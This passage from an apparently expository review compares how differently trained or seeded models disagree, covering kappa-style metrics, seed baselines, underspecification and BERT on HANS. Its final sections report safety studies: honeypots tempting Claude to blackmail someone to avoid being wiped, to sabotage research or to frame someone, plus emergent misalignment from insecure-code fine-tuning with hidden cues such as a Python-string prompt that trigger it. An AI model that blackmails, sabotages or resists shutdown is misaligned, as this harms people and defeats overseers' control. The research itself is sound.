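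$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{o} P_i(o)\,Q_i(o).$$

To calculate the agreement expected by chance, let $\bar p_f$ and $\bar p_g$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Goel et al. suppose that independent models spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. With $K_i$ options in question $i$,

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_f\,\bar p_g + (1-\bar p_f)(1-\bar p_g)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K_i-1},$$

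and CAPA has the same form as kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^{p}_{\text{obs}}-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}{1-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}.$$

When probabilities are unavailable, one can assign probability 1 to the option the model chose and 0 to the rest. On two-option questions, this version reduces to error consistency. On the six questions above, it gives 0.43, whereas error consistency gave 1.

Checking whether the models give the same wrong answer can change the conclusion drawn from the table. Suppose the inputs there are questions with four options. The two models are wrong together on 25% of the shifted questions. If they always choose the same wrong option on those questions, CAPA without probabilities is 0.49, and if they never do, it is 0.06. Error consistency is 0.375 in both cases. In distribution, the corresponding CAPA values are 0.17 and 0.07, so the shift may have made the models more alike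 or slightly less alike.

The assumption about wrong options is a simplification. Goel et al. defend it on the grounds that the labels A to D in a multiple-choice test have no fixed meaning. But one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and two otherwise unrelated models may both choose it.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can also be 0 for two identical models. Suppose both models give the correct option 60% and the other option 40% on every two-option question. The observed agreement is $0.6^2+0.4^2 = 0.52$, and the expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. Jensen-Shannon divergence is correctly zero for this pair. CAPA treats low confidence as low agreement, which matters under a shift that makes models less certain. It therefore helps to also calculate the CAPA of each model with itself, or to use the version without probabilities.

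### Two runs of the same recipe

None of these measures has a fixed threshold for counting two models as different. Models trained with the same architecture, data and settings but different random seeds already disagree. The natural baseline is therefore the disagreement between two such models on the same inputs.

This baseline varies a great deal. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues trained image classifiers ten times on each of several datasets (*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, 2021). Zhou, Savova and Wang fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task (*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, 2025). The last column of the table below shows disagreement divided by the error rate.

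| Model and dataset | Average accuracy | Disagreement between runs | Ratio to error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 0.95 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 73.3% | 26.8% | 1.00 |
| ResNet-v2-50, ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 0.63 |
| ResNet-v2-50, iNaturalist (species) | 61.0% | 27.0% | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa-large, SST-2 (sentiment) | 95.7% | 1.9% | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa-large, BoolQ (yes-no questions) | 85.1% | 5.2% | 0.35 |

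Two ImageNet models that disagree on 15% of the test images thus differ no more than two runs of this ResNet do. On BoolQ, 15% disagreement would be almost three times the baseline.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two training runs disagreed about as often as each of them erred on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. If this holds, the baseline disagreement can be predicted from the error rate of a single run. They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble of all possible runs is well calibrated, meaning roughly that when 70% of runs choose an answer, it is right 70% of the time.

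The proof also covers shifted inputs, as long as calibration holds on them. Jiang et al. tested this on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories, by training on one style and testing on the others. For networks already trained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately in all but three cases, which were training on photographs and testing on cartoons, training on photographs and testing on sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

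If it held in the worked case, two runs of one recipe would disagree on about 5% of ordinary inputs and 40% of shifted ones. The two models in the table disagree on slightly more of the ordinary inputs, 8% to 9%. On the shifted inputs they disagree on 30% to 55%, depending on how often they choose the same wrong answer. They may therefore disagree no more under the shift than two runs of one recipe would.

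But the equality does not remove the need to train the second run. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular in practice, since checking calibration on a new distribution requires the labels that the method was meant to avoid. They also found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, which is when the estimate would matter most. The ratios in the table above range from 0.35 to 1.00, so the equality fails for some recipes even in distribution.

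The baseline has to come from the same inputs as the comparison. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), changing which examples ended up in the test set moved one estimate of disagreement between retrained models by 5.6 percentage points. Differences between methods on the same test set moved less, by 3.9 points at most. Both recipes need reruns too, because one may be much less stable than the other. If $f'$ and $g'$ are second runs of the recipes behind $f$ and $g$, a reasonable measure of the difference due to the recipes is

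$$D(f,g)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(f,f')+D(g,g')\big].$$

This difference can still reflect accuracy if one recipe is better than the other. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, mostly avoided this problem by comparing models with ImageNet accuracies between 74% and 78%. They first compared reruns of a ResNet-50, then models with other settings, architectures, training objectives and datasets. The share of images that only one of the two models got right grew along that sequence, and accuracy is unlikely to be the cause because it varied so little.

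Fixing the seed does not always bring the baseline disagreement to zero. Bhojanapalli and colleagues kept the initial weights, data order and image augmentations the same over five runs on CIFAR-10. The resulting models were identical when trained on CPUs, but disagreed on 3.7% of test images when trained on GPUs, where the order of arithmetic operations can vary.

Klabunde and colleagues list two ways to summarise disagreement among more than two runs. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one pair of models disagrees, and discrepancy is the largest disagreement between any pair. Adding runs can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so comparing recipes by ambiguity requires the same number of runs of each.

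### How many inputs are enough

Kappa is a noisy statistic, especially when errors are rare. Klein and colleagues estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw $N$ inputs at random from the original $N$, with repeats allowed, keeping the two models' results on each input paired, and recalculate kappa. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the confidence interval. Geirhos and colleagues warn that many papers still use Cohen's original formula for the interval, which later statisticians showed to be wrong.

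The corrected large-sample formula gives these approximate 95% intervals for the worked case:

| Number of inputs in each set | In distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.16 ± 0.24 | 0.375 ± 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 ± 0.11 | 0.375 ± 0.06 |

With 200 inputs in each set, the apparent rise in consistency could easily be chance, but with 1,000 it is about 3.5 times its standard error. The in-distribution estimate is less precise because it depends on so few errors. Among 200 in-distribution inputs, we would expect only two that both models get wrong. When the sample is very small and accuracy is nearly perfect, kappa also tends to be too low, because one of the models may make no errors, which makes kappa zero.

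Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 inputs on which accuracy is around 75%, and no more than 90%. Good models exceed that limit on many ordinary test sets, which is a purely statistical reason to compare them on harder, shifted inputs. When Klein et al. added confidence intervals to a published ranking of 52 image models by their error consistency with people, every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours', and most of the differences between adjacent models were not stable. The broad ranking was stable. Re-ranking the models on resampled data gave an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the original order, so about 94% of pairs kept their relative order.

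Resampling the inputs covers only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of inputs. The two trained models stay fixed, so a narrow interval shows that these particular models differ, but another pair of runs might give a different result. Claims about training recipes require several runs of each recipe. Zhou and colleagues averaged disagreement over all ten pairs from their five runs. Each run belongs to four of those pairs, so the ten values are not independent, and treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty in the average.

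## Models that differ only in random seed

Comparing several runs of the same training recipe is the simplest way to learn what out-of-distribution inputs can reveal about differences between models, because the runs differ only through randomness in training.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT a hundred times on MNLI to label sentence pairs as entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction or neutral. On 9,815 held-out MNLI examples, all hundred models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were all right on 6,526 examples and all wrong on 526, so the seed affected correctness on only the remaining 28%. On average, two models gave different labels to 6.9% of the examples, and each model erred on about 16%, which gives a ratio of disagreement to error of 0.43. This is close to the ratios for the RoBERTa models of Zhou and colleagues, so these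 are ordinary reruns by the standard of the previous section.

The same models then labelled the sentence pairs in HANS, which treats contradiction and neutral as a single answer, "non-entailment", so guessing would score 50%. A model that always followed the word-overlap rule would score 0% on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

The two narrower rules in HANS are that a premise implies any unbroken sequence of its words and that it implies any complete phrase or clause inside it. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the hundred models, with the mean in brackets.

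| Rule | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 93% to 98% (96%) | 5% to 55% (28%) |
| Unbroken sequence | 98% to 100% (99%) | 1% to 14% (5%) |
| Phrase or clause | 96% to 100% (99%) | 3% to 24% (13%) |

Accuracy varied fairly little across models in five of the six categories, in two cases because nearly every model followed the rule and failed. It varied much more on pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule. Within that category, accuracy on subject-object swaps, such as swapping the doctor and the lawyer, ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The range was about as wide for sentences with prepositional phrases (4% to 76%), relative clauses (9% to 67%) and conjunctions (12% to 72%), but all hundred models failed on passives (0% to 4%). Accuracy also varied widely in one part of the phrase-or-clause category. It ranged from 14% to 70% on pairs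 such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", although accuracy on the category as a whole stayed below 25%.

The best and worst models on the swaps must disagree on at least 66% of them. Two models picked at random give a fairer comparison with MNLI, where the average pair disagreed on 6.9% of examples. Swap accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs, so a random pair would typically differ in accuracy by about 18 points and disagree on at least that share of the swaps.

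No run did reliably well on the swaps, since even the highest accuracy, 66%, is only modestly better than guessing. HANS therefore separates models that always follow the word-overlap rule from models that follow it some of the time. Part of the spread may also reflect how readily a model answers "entailment". Among the pairs where a rule gives the right answer, accuracy varied most for conjunctions (72% to 92%) and for clauses introduced by words like "because" (81% to 100%). Accuracy for both constructions also varied widely on the pairs where a rule gives the wrong answer. This would happen if some runs answered "entailment" less often for a whole construction without analysing its grammar any better. The ranges can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the runs with low accuracy on one set of pairs had high accuracy on the other.

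McCoy et al. attribute the variation to local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve. Many such settings fit MNLI equally well, so the initial weights and the order of the examples determine which one a run reaches. To reduce the variation, they suggest models with stronger built-in preferences among rules, or training data that covers more kinds of sentence.

### Underspecification

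D'Amour and colleagues state this result in general terms. A training procedure picks a model $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$. The subset $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains the models it could return that have similar, near-optimal expected loss on the training distribution $P$. The procedure is underspecified if $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains many models. This matters when those models behave differently on another distribution.

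Underspecification should produce a different pattern of failure from a shortcut that improves accuracy on the training distribution. D'Amour et al. cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate model for those data had to use it. Every good run should therefore fail in the same way once the ink is gone. If the training procedure is underspecified, some runs fail under the shift and others do not. D'Amour et al. therefore look for a spread between seeds that is large, hard to predict from ordinary test accuracy, and too systematic to be chance.

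The experiment used 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in seed. It also used 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. These copies differed in seed and in how the new layer's weights were initialized. The stress tests were ImageNet-C at its highest severity and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy ± standard deviation across runs, in percentage points.

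| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The spread in accuracy across ResNet-50 runs was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on clean ones. For BiT, the spread grew by a similar factor on images with altered contrast. The behaviour that varies with the seed thus depends on the training recipe, and a single stress test could easily miss it. Accuracy on clean images was little help in choosing a run, since its correlation with accuracy on each corruption was indistinguishable from zero. Averaging the predictions of many runs normally beats any single run, but on pixelated images the average of all 50 ResNets was less accurate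 than the best one.

Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. Most of that rise accompanies the fall in accuracy, since the ratio of disagreement to error rate rose only from 0.66 to 0.69. For BiT, the ratio rose from 0.46 to 0.53. A permutation test gives better evidence of a systematic difference. It estimates how much the runs' accuracies would vary if errors were distributed among them at random. The accuracies did not vary significantly more than that on ImageNet (p = 0.20 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT), but they did on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 and below 0.001).

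D'Amour et al. fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the initial weights of the fine-tuning stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. AUC varied more between runs on 287 photographs from a fifth type of camera than on the 3,712 photographs in the ordinary test set. Smaller samples produce more variation, but the difference was still significant in a test that accounted for sample size (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). On each of the four training camera types, two of the ten models also had almost the same calibration, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the true frequency of disease about equally well. Their calibration curves were clearly different on the fifth type. A clinic that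 set a referral threshold using the first four types could therefore get quite different referrals from the two models after buying a new type of camera.

D'Amour et al. also found differences in individual decisions between two networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records and differ only in seed. They took records from the early morning, changed the time to late evening and kept only the results of a standard panel of blood tests. These changes removed 1,700 of one network's warnings and 1,663 of the other's, but only 646 of the removed warnings were the same.

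### Separating real differences from test-set noise

Two runs can score differently on a finite test set even if they would be equally accurate over the whole distribution. Each borderline input acts like a coin flip, and one run may happen to win more of the flips. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to separate this noise from real differences. Let $f$ be the model from a random run, and let $\varepsilon(x)$ be the share of runs that get input $x$ wrong. Averaged over test sets $S$ of $n$ items,

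$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_f(L_S(f))\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\mathrm{Var}_f(L_P(f)) + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\varepsilon(x)(1-\varepsilon(x))\big].$$

The first term on the right is the real variance in error rate between runs, and the second is noise that shrinks as the test set grows. With enough runs, one can measure the total variance and every $\varepsilon(x)$ on a test set, then subtract the noise term from the total to estimate the real variance.

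Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT a thousand times each on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Jordan also trained image classifiers from scratch. The standard deviations are again in percentage points.

| Model and test set | Measured between runs | Estimated real difference |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
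| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |

For BERT-base, real differences between seeds account for only about 7% of the measured variance. BERT-large has almost the same amount of noise, but its real differences are far larger and account for 86% of the variance. Fine-tuning BERT-large is known to be unstable, and some runs are bad. An ordinary test set can therefore reveal differences between seeds when the training recipe is unstable enough.

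For the CIFAR-10 networks, choosing the best seeds barely improved accuracy on held-out data. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of 60,000 runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, their accuracy was only 0.02 points above average. Small test sets can make seeds look more important than they are. On COPA, a task of choosing the likelier cause or effect, Zhou et al. report a variance of 12.83 over five seeds, or a standard deviation of 3.6 points. COPA's public validation set has 100 questions, so noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points.

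The real differences between runs were much larger on shifted images. Jordan tested a thousand ResNet-18 networks on five sets of images. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.071 on ImageNetV2, 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. With a standard deviation of 0.257, a group of 50 runs would on average include two that differ by more than a point in true accuracy on sketches. A run that did well on one shifted set was rarely better on another, so the seeds do not differ in general robustness. The only correlation of any size was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch ($R^2 = 0.14$), which both contain many drawings.

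The formula also applies to the BERT models of McCoy et al. On MNLI, a pair disagreed on 6.9% of examples, so the average of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is at most half of that. With 9,815 examples, noise contributes a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points. A hundred draws from a normal distribution typically span about five standard deviations, so noise could produce a range of up to 0.9 points. The observed range was 1.2, so much of it may be noise. HANS has a thousand swaps, for which noise contributes a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. The observed standard deviation was 17 points, so nearly all of that spread is a real difference in how the models treat such sentences.

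Networks with equal accuracy over the whole distribution can still give different answers on individual inputs, even when their training differed only slightly. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of a long CIFAR-10 training run, and the resulting network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of the test images. Changing the whole seed produced disagreement on 5.19%. The number used as a seed therefore has no special influence. Training amplifies any small disturbance, which also explains why the GPU runs of Bhojanapalli and colleagues differed even with every seed fixed.

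### Separate regions of the loss surface

A real difference in accuracy might still be one of degree, with all runs using the same mixture of cues in slightly different proportions. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for a sharper division by examining the weights of the same hundred BERT models, which other researchers have also used to test representational similarity measures. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two models, the mixtures

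$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1,$$

lie on a straight line between them. One can run each mixture as a model and compute its loss on held-out MNLI data. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected low region of the loss surface. If it rises in the middle, a barrier separates them.

Juneja et al. compared the five models that did best on the contradicting word-overlap pairs of HANS with the five that did worst. Lines between two good models, or between two bad ones, mostly had no large barrier, but lines from a good model to a bad one did. They then grouped all hundred models, using the highest barrier on any segment of the line between two models as the distance between them. The grouping used only MNLI data, yet a model's position relative to the two groups predicted its HANS accuracy. The sharpness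 of a model's minimum, which some theories link to generalisation, did not predict it well.

Neither basin is better in every respect. Models in the larger basin take account of grammatical structure and do better on word-overlap pairs, but they tend to adopt the phrase-or-clause rule. Models in the smaller basin treat a sentence more like a bag of words, so they are less prone to the phrase-or-clause error, which requires recognising a clause. The boundary between the basins is gradual, and models near it behave a little like those on the other side.

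Juneja et al. repeated the analysis on pairs of questions from Quora, where the task is to spot duplicates, and again found that a model's basin predicted its performance on a stress test with reordered words. As these models trained, those near the boundary between basins sometimes drifted towards the better one, but those well inside the worse basin moved further in, so longer training would not have helped them.

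This evidence supports the local-minimum explanation and makes it unlikely that HANS scores vary only because some models answer "entailment" more readily than others. The difference between the two basins is also visible in distribution. Their distributions of MNLI accuracy differed significantly, and the barriers appear on MNLI data. HANS made the difference large and interpretable, but someone with access to the weights could have detected it without shifted inputs.

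### Pretraining seeds

The hundred BERT models all started from the same pretrained weights, and McCoy et al. guessed that repeating the pretraining too would make them vary even more. D'Amour et al. pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each copy twenty times on MNLI. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was only 0.07. For each stress test they report an $F$ statistic, which compares the variation between pretraining runs with the variation within them. With twenty fine-tuning runs per group, the share of variance due to the pretraining seed is roughly

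$$\frac{F-1}{F-1+20}.$$

On HANS, $F$ was 4.95, which implies that the pretraining seed accounted for about a sixth of the variance between models. On a stress test that adds spelling errors to MNLI, $F$ was 25.1, which implies a little over half. Five pretraining runs are too few to estimate these shares precisely, but both pretraining and fine-tuning clearly mattered.

All of these models, including BERT-large with its 340 million parameters, are small by current standards. More recent studies have concentrated on pretraining seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was largely stable across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model whose loss had spiked during training. Individual answers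 were less stable. On two tests of science questions, Cohen's kappa between seeds was near 0.5 at the end of training. If the models use the four options about equally often, this means that two of them disagree on about three questions in eight.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same models to find where in ordinary text the seeds differ. They measured the KL divergence between two seeds' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). Early in training, all seeds learn the overall frequencies of tokens and become very similar. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, they start to use context and move apart, even as each gets better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest end up about as far apart as they began. The models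 converge well on common tokens and grammatical words, but on rare tokens they finish training further apart than they started. These results fit the earlier expectation that accurate models differ mainly on uncommon inputs, and suggest that larger models converge more, at least up to 410 million parameters.

Models that agree in predicting text may still respond differently to fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the models had to infer its position from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all outside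 them, while the out-of-distribution test mixed cities from both groups.

The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but peak accuracy on the mixed cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30. Just two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, and models that failed on mixed cities did as well on the familiar kind of example as models that succeeded. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models of middling quality. BERT on HANS may be such a case, which would explain why fine-tuning seeds alone made so much difference there.

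Yang and Park also tested whether the models' internal representation of the cities caused the difference. Using only pretraining text, they trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's activations in a single layer, and they continued this training during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed cities rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they instead trained the poor models to match the good model's output probabilities, accuracy stayed at about 0.07. This was despite the poor models' most likely next token matching the good model's 81% of the time before this training and slightly more often afterwards. In a separate version of the experiment, giving every model the true coordinates raised average accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90, while shuffled coordinates did not help. The representation therefore limits what fine-tuning can achieve in this task, but no measurement of it reliably identified the good models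 in advance.

The effect also appears across the ten seeds of Pythia, though less strongly. Yang and Park fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds at 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. The larger model was better on average, but its accuracy varied at least as much between seeds.

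In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 150 models of a billion parameters each. Two models' refusal rates across a set of adversarial prompts correlated at 0.984 if the models shared a pretraining run, 0.811 if they shared only the pretraining data, and 0.779 if they shared neither.

### Do larger models still vary?

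There is little evidence from models with more than a billion parameters because the experiments are expensive. *PolyPythias* mentions ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters, but their developers did not release the checkpoints. Comparisons across several seeds are rare even for fine-tuning, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which uses three seeds.

The largest models fine-tuned with several seeds come from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Those questions are far from the fine-tuning data, so they serve as an out-of-distribution test. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and found the effect consistently across seeds in only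 two. The other ten showed it under some seeds or not at all, so the count doesn't show how often the seed alone decided the outcome. It does mean that one fine-tuning run is weak evidence about how a recipe will behave.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to reach different local minima. They looked for runs that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better on unrelated questions, and found no strong examples. For that task, models with similar training loss may generalise in much the same way, unlike BERT models on HANS. But they varied only the schedule, and only for one task. In Yang and Park's experiments, most of the variation came from pretraining, which changing the fine-tuning schedule does not affect.

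## Language models and agents trained in different ways to the same score

Models trained in different ways can reach the same score but learn different things, so their behaviour on other inputs depends on the developer's choice of training data as well as on chance. To show this, a researcher has to establish that the models score the same on the trained task. Some experiments measure this, and others infer it from the design of the training data.

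### Ethical dilemmas and ethical advice

Anthropic tests its Claude models with honeypots, fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, Claude has to process emails which reveal that the company is about to wipe it and that the person responsible is having an affair, so Claude could blackmail that person. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it then misbehaved, averaged over three honeypots that involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

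| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with refusals and ethical reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only advises them. For example, a security architect at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act more often without human approval. In the honeypots, Claude has to act on its own, using software tools.

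The model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas and the one trained on 3 million tokens of advice had about the same score. Kutasov et al. then ran an automated audit covering a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve the audit results, while the advice model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. They chart these scores but don't state the size of the gap.

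Agreement was measured here only as an average rate, but the rates are so low that the two models' outcomes must match in nearly every trial. The honeypots are close to the training data of only one model. For the other, the advice model, they were already a distribution-shifted test, and the audit was a second one.

The two training sets differ in the quality of their answers as well as the type of situation. Claude rewrote every answer in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the advice-trained model misbehaved in 19% of trials, hardly better than with no extra training. For the test-like dilemmas, Kutasov et al. improved the answers only by adding an instruction when sampling them, and they removed that instruction before training. Some of the advice model's advantage may come from better answers, and a model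 trained on test-like dilemmas with equally careful answers might have done better on the audit.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which also passed the test. This is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

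Later training did not remove such differences. Kutasov et al. trained three of four versions of a smaller model on documents about the constitution, then gave all four the same reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The versions that started out better aligned remained so.

### Insecure code and its controls

Research on emergent misalignment has compared models with controls from the start. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the three datasets that Betley and colleagues built in 2025. In the first, users ask for help with Python tasks and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. The second has secure code in reply to the same requests. The third, called educational, has the same insecure code as the first, but the users give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class.

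Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on each dataset and asked them questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" GPT-4o trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and neither control became broadly misaligned. The 20% comes from eight questions that the team picked because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

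The educational model is the more informative control because it learned to write the same code. Betley and colleagues suggested that it stays aligned because the assistant's answers can be explained without assuming bad intentions. But the two models' agreement in distribution is assumed from the shared answers in their training data, not measured by comparing how often they write insecure code for new requests.

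*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code on four models. The table gives average alignment scores out of 100 on the same eight questions, judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
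| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

For Qwen3-235B, fine-tuning on secure code also produces about a third of the drop, so fine-tuning itself is partly responsible. Costa and Vicente did measure agreement on general knowledge, using 228 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Accuracy did not detectably fall for any of the four models after training on insecure code. The models also differed on inputs that invite no harmful answer. When GPT-4o filled in a questionnaire about moral values in the roles of 100 different people, 19% of its ratings were at the ends of the scale before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

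Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and tested each copy on the trained task, writing insecure code, and on 240 unrelated prompts. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last copy without significant misalignment had on average already acquired 93% of the coding skill. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired all of it by step 8 of 40, when its answers to the unrelated prompts were not significantly worse than those of a model trained on secure code. By the end of the run, they were 4.42 points worse on a ten-point scale. The step 8 and final copies are a better matched pair than the insecure and educational models because they come from the same run and have the same measured skill.

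The separation was less clean for other training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared, on average, after the models had learned only 38.6% of the task. Questions about safety and harm are much closer to medical advice than to Python code, so they are a milder shift for these models.

Other follow-ups varied the narrow task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to the same questions in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers from any of the fields produced broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank. They also found a direction in GPT-4o's activations,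 associated with morally dubious characters, that was more active in the misaligned models. Adding this direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misalignment.

Two models that both pass the standard questions can still behave differently on other questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 seven times on the educational data and seven times on secure code. Both groups gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions were phrased like a teacher's request for class materials, the educational models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and the secure models almost never did. GPT-4o showed no such difference, and its rate after educational training was only 0.3%.

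Mixing harmful data with harmless data produced larger hidden differences. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. This model matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip. A shifted test can miss a difference if it lacks the cue that the model learned, and someone who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess that cue.

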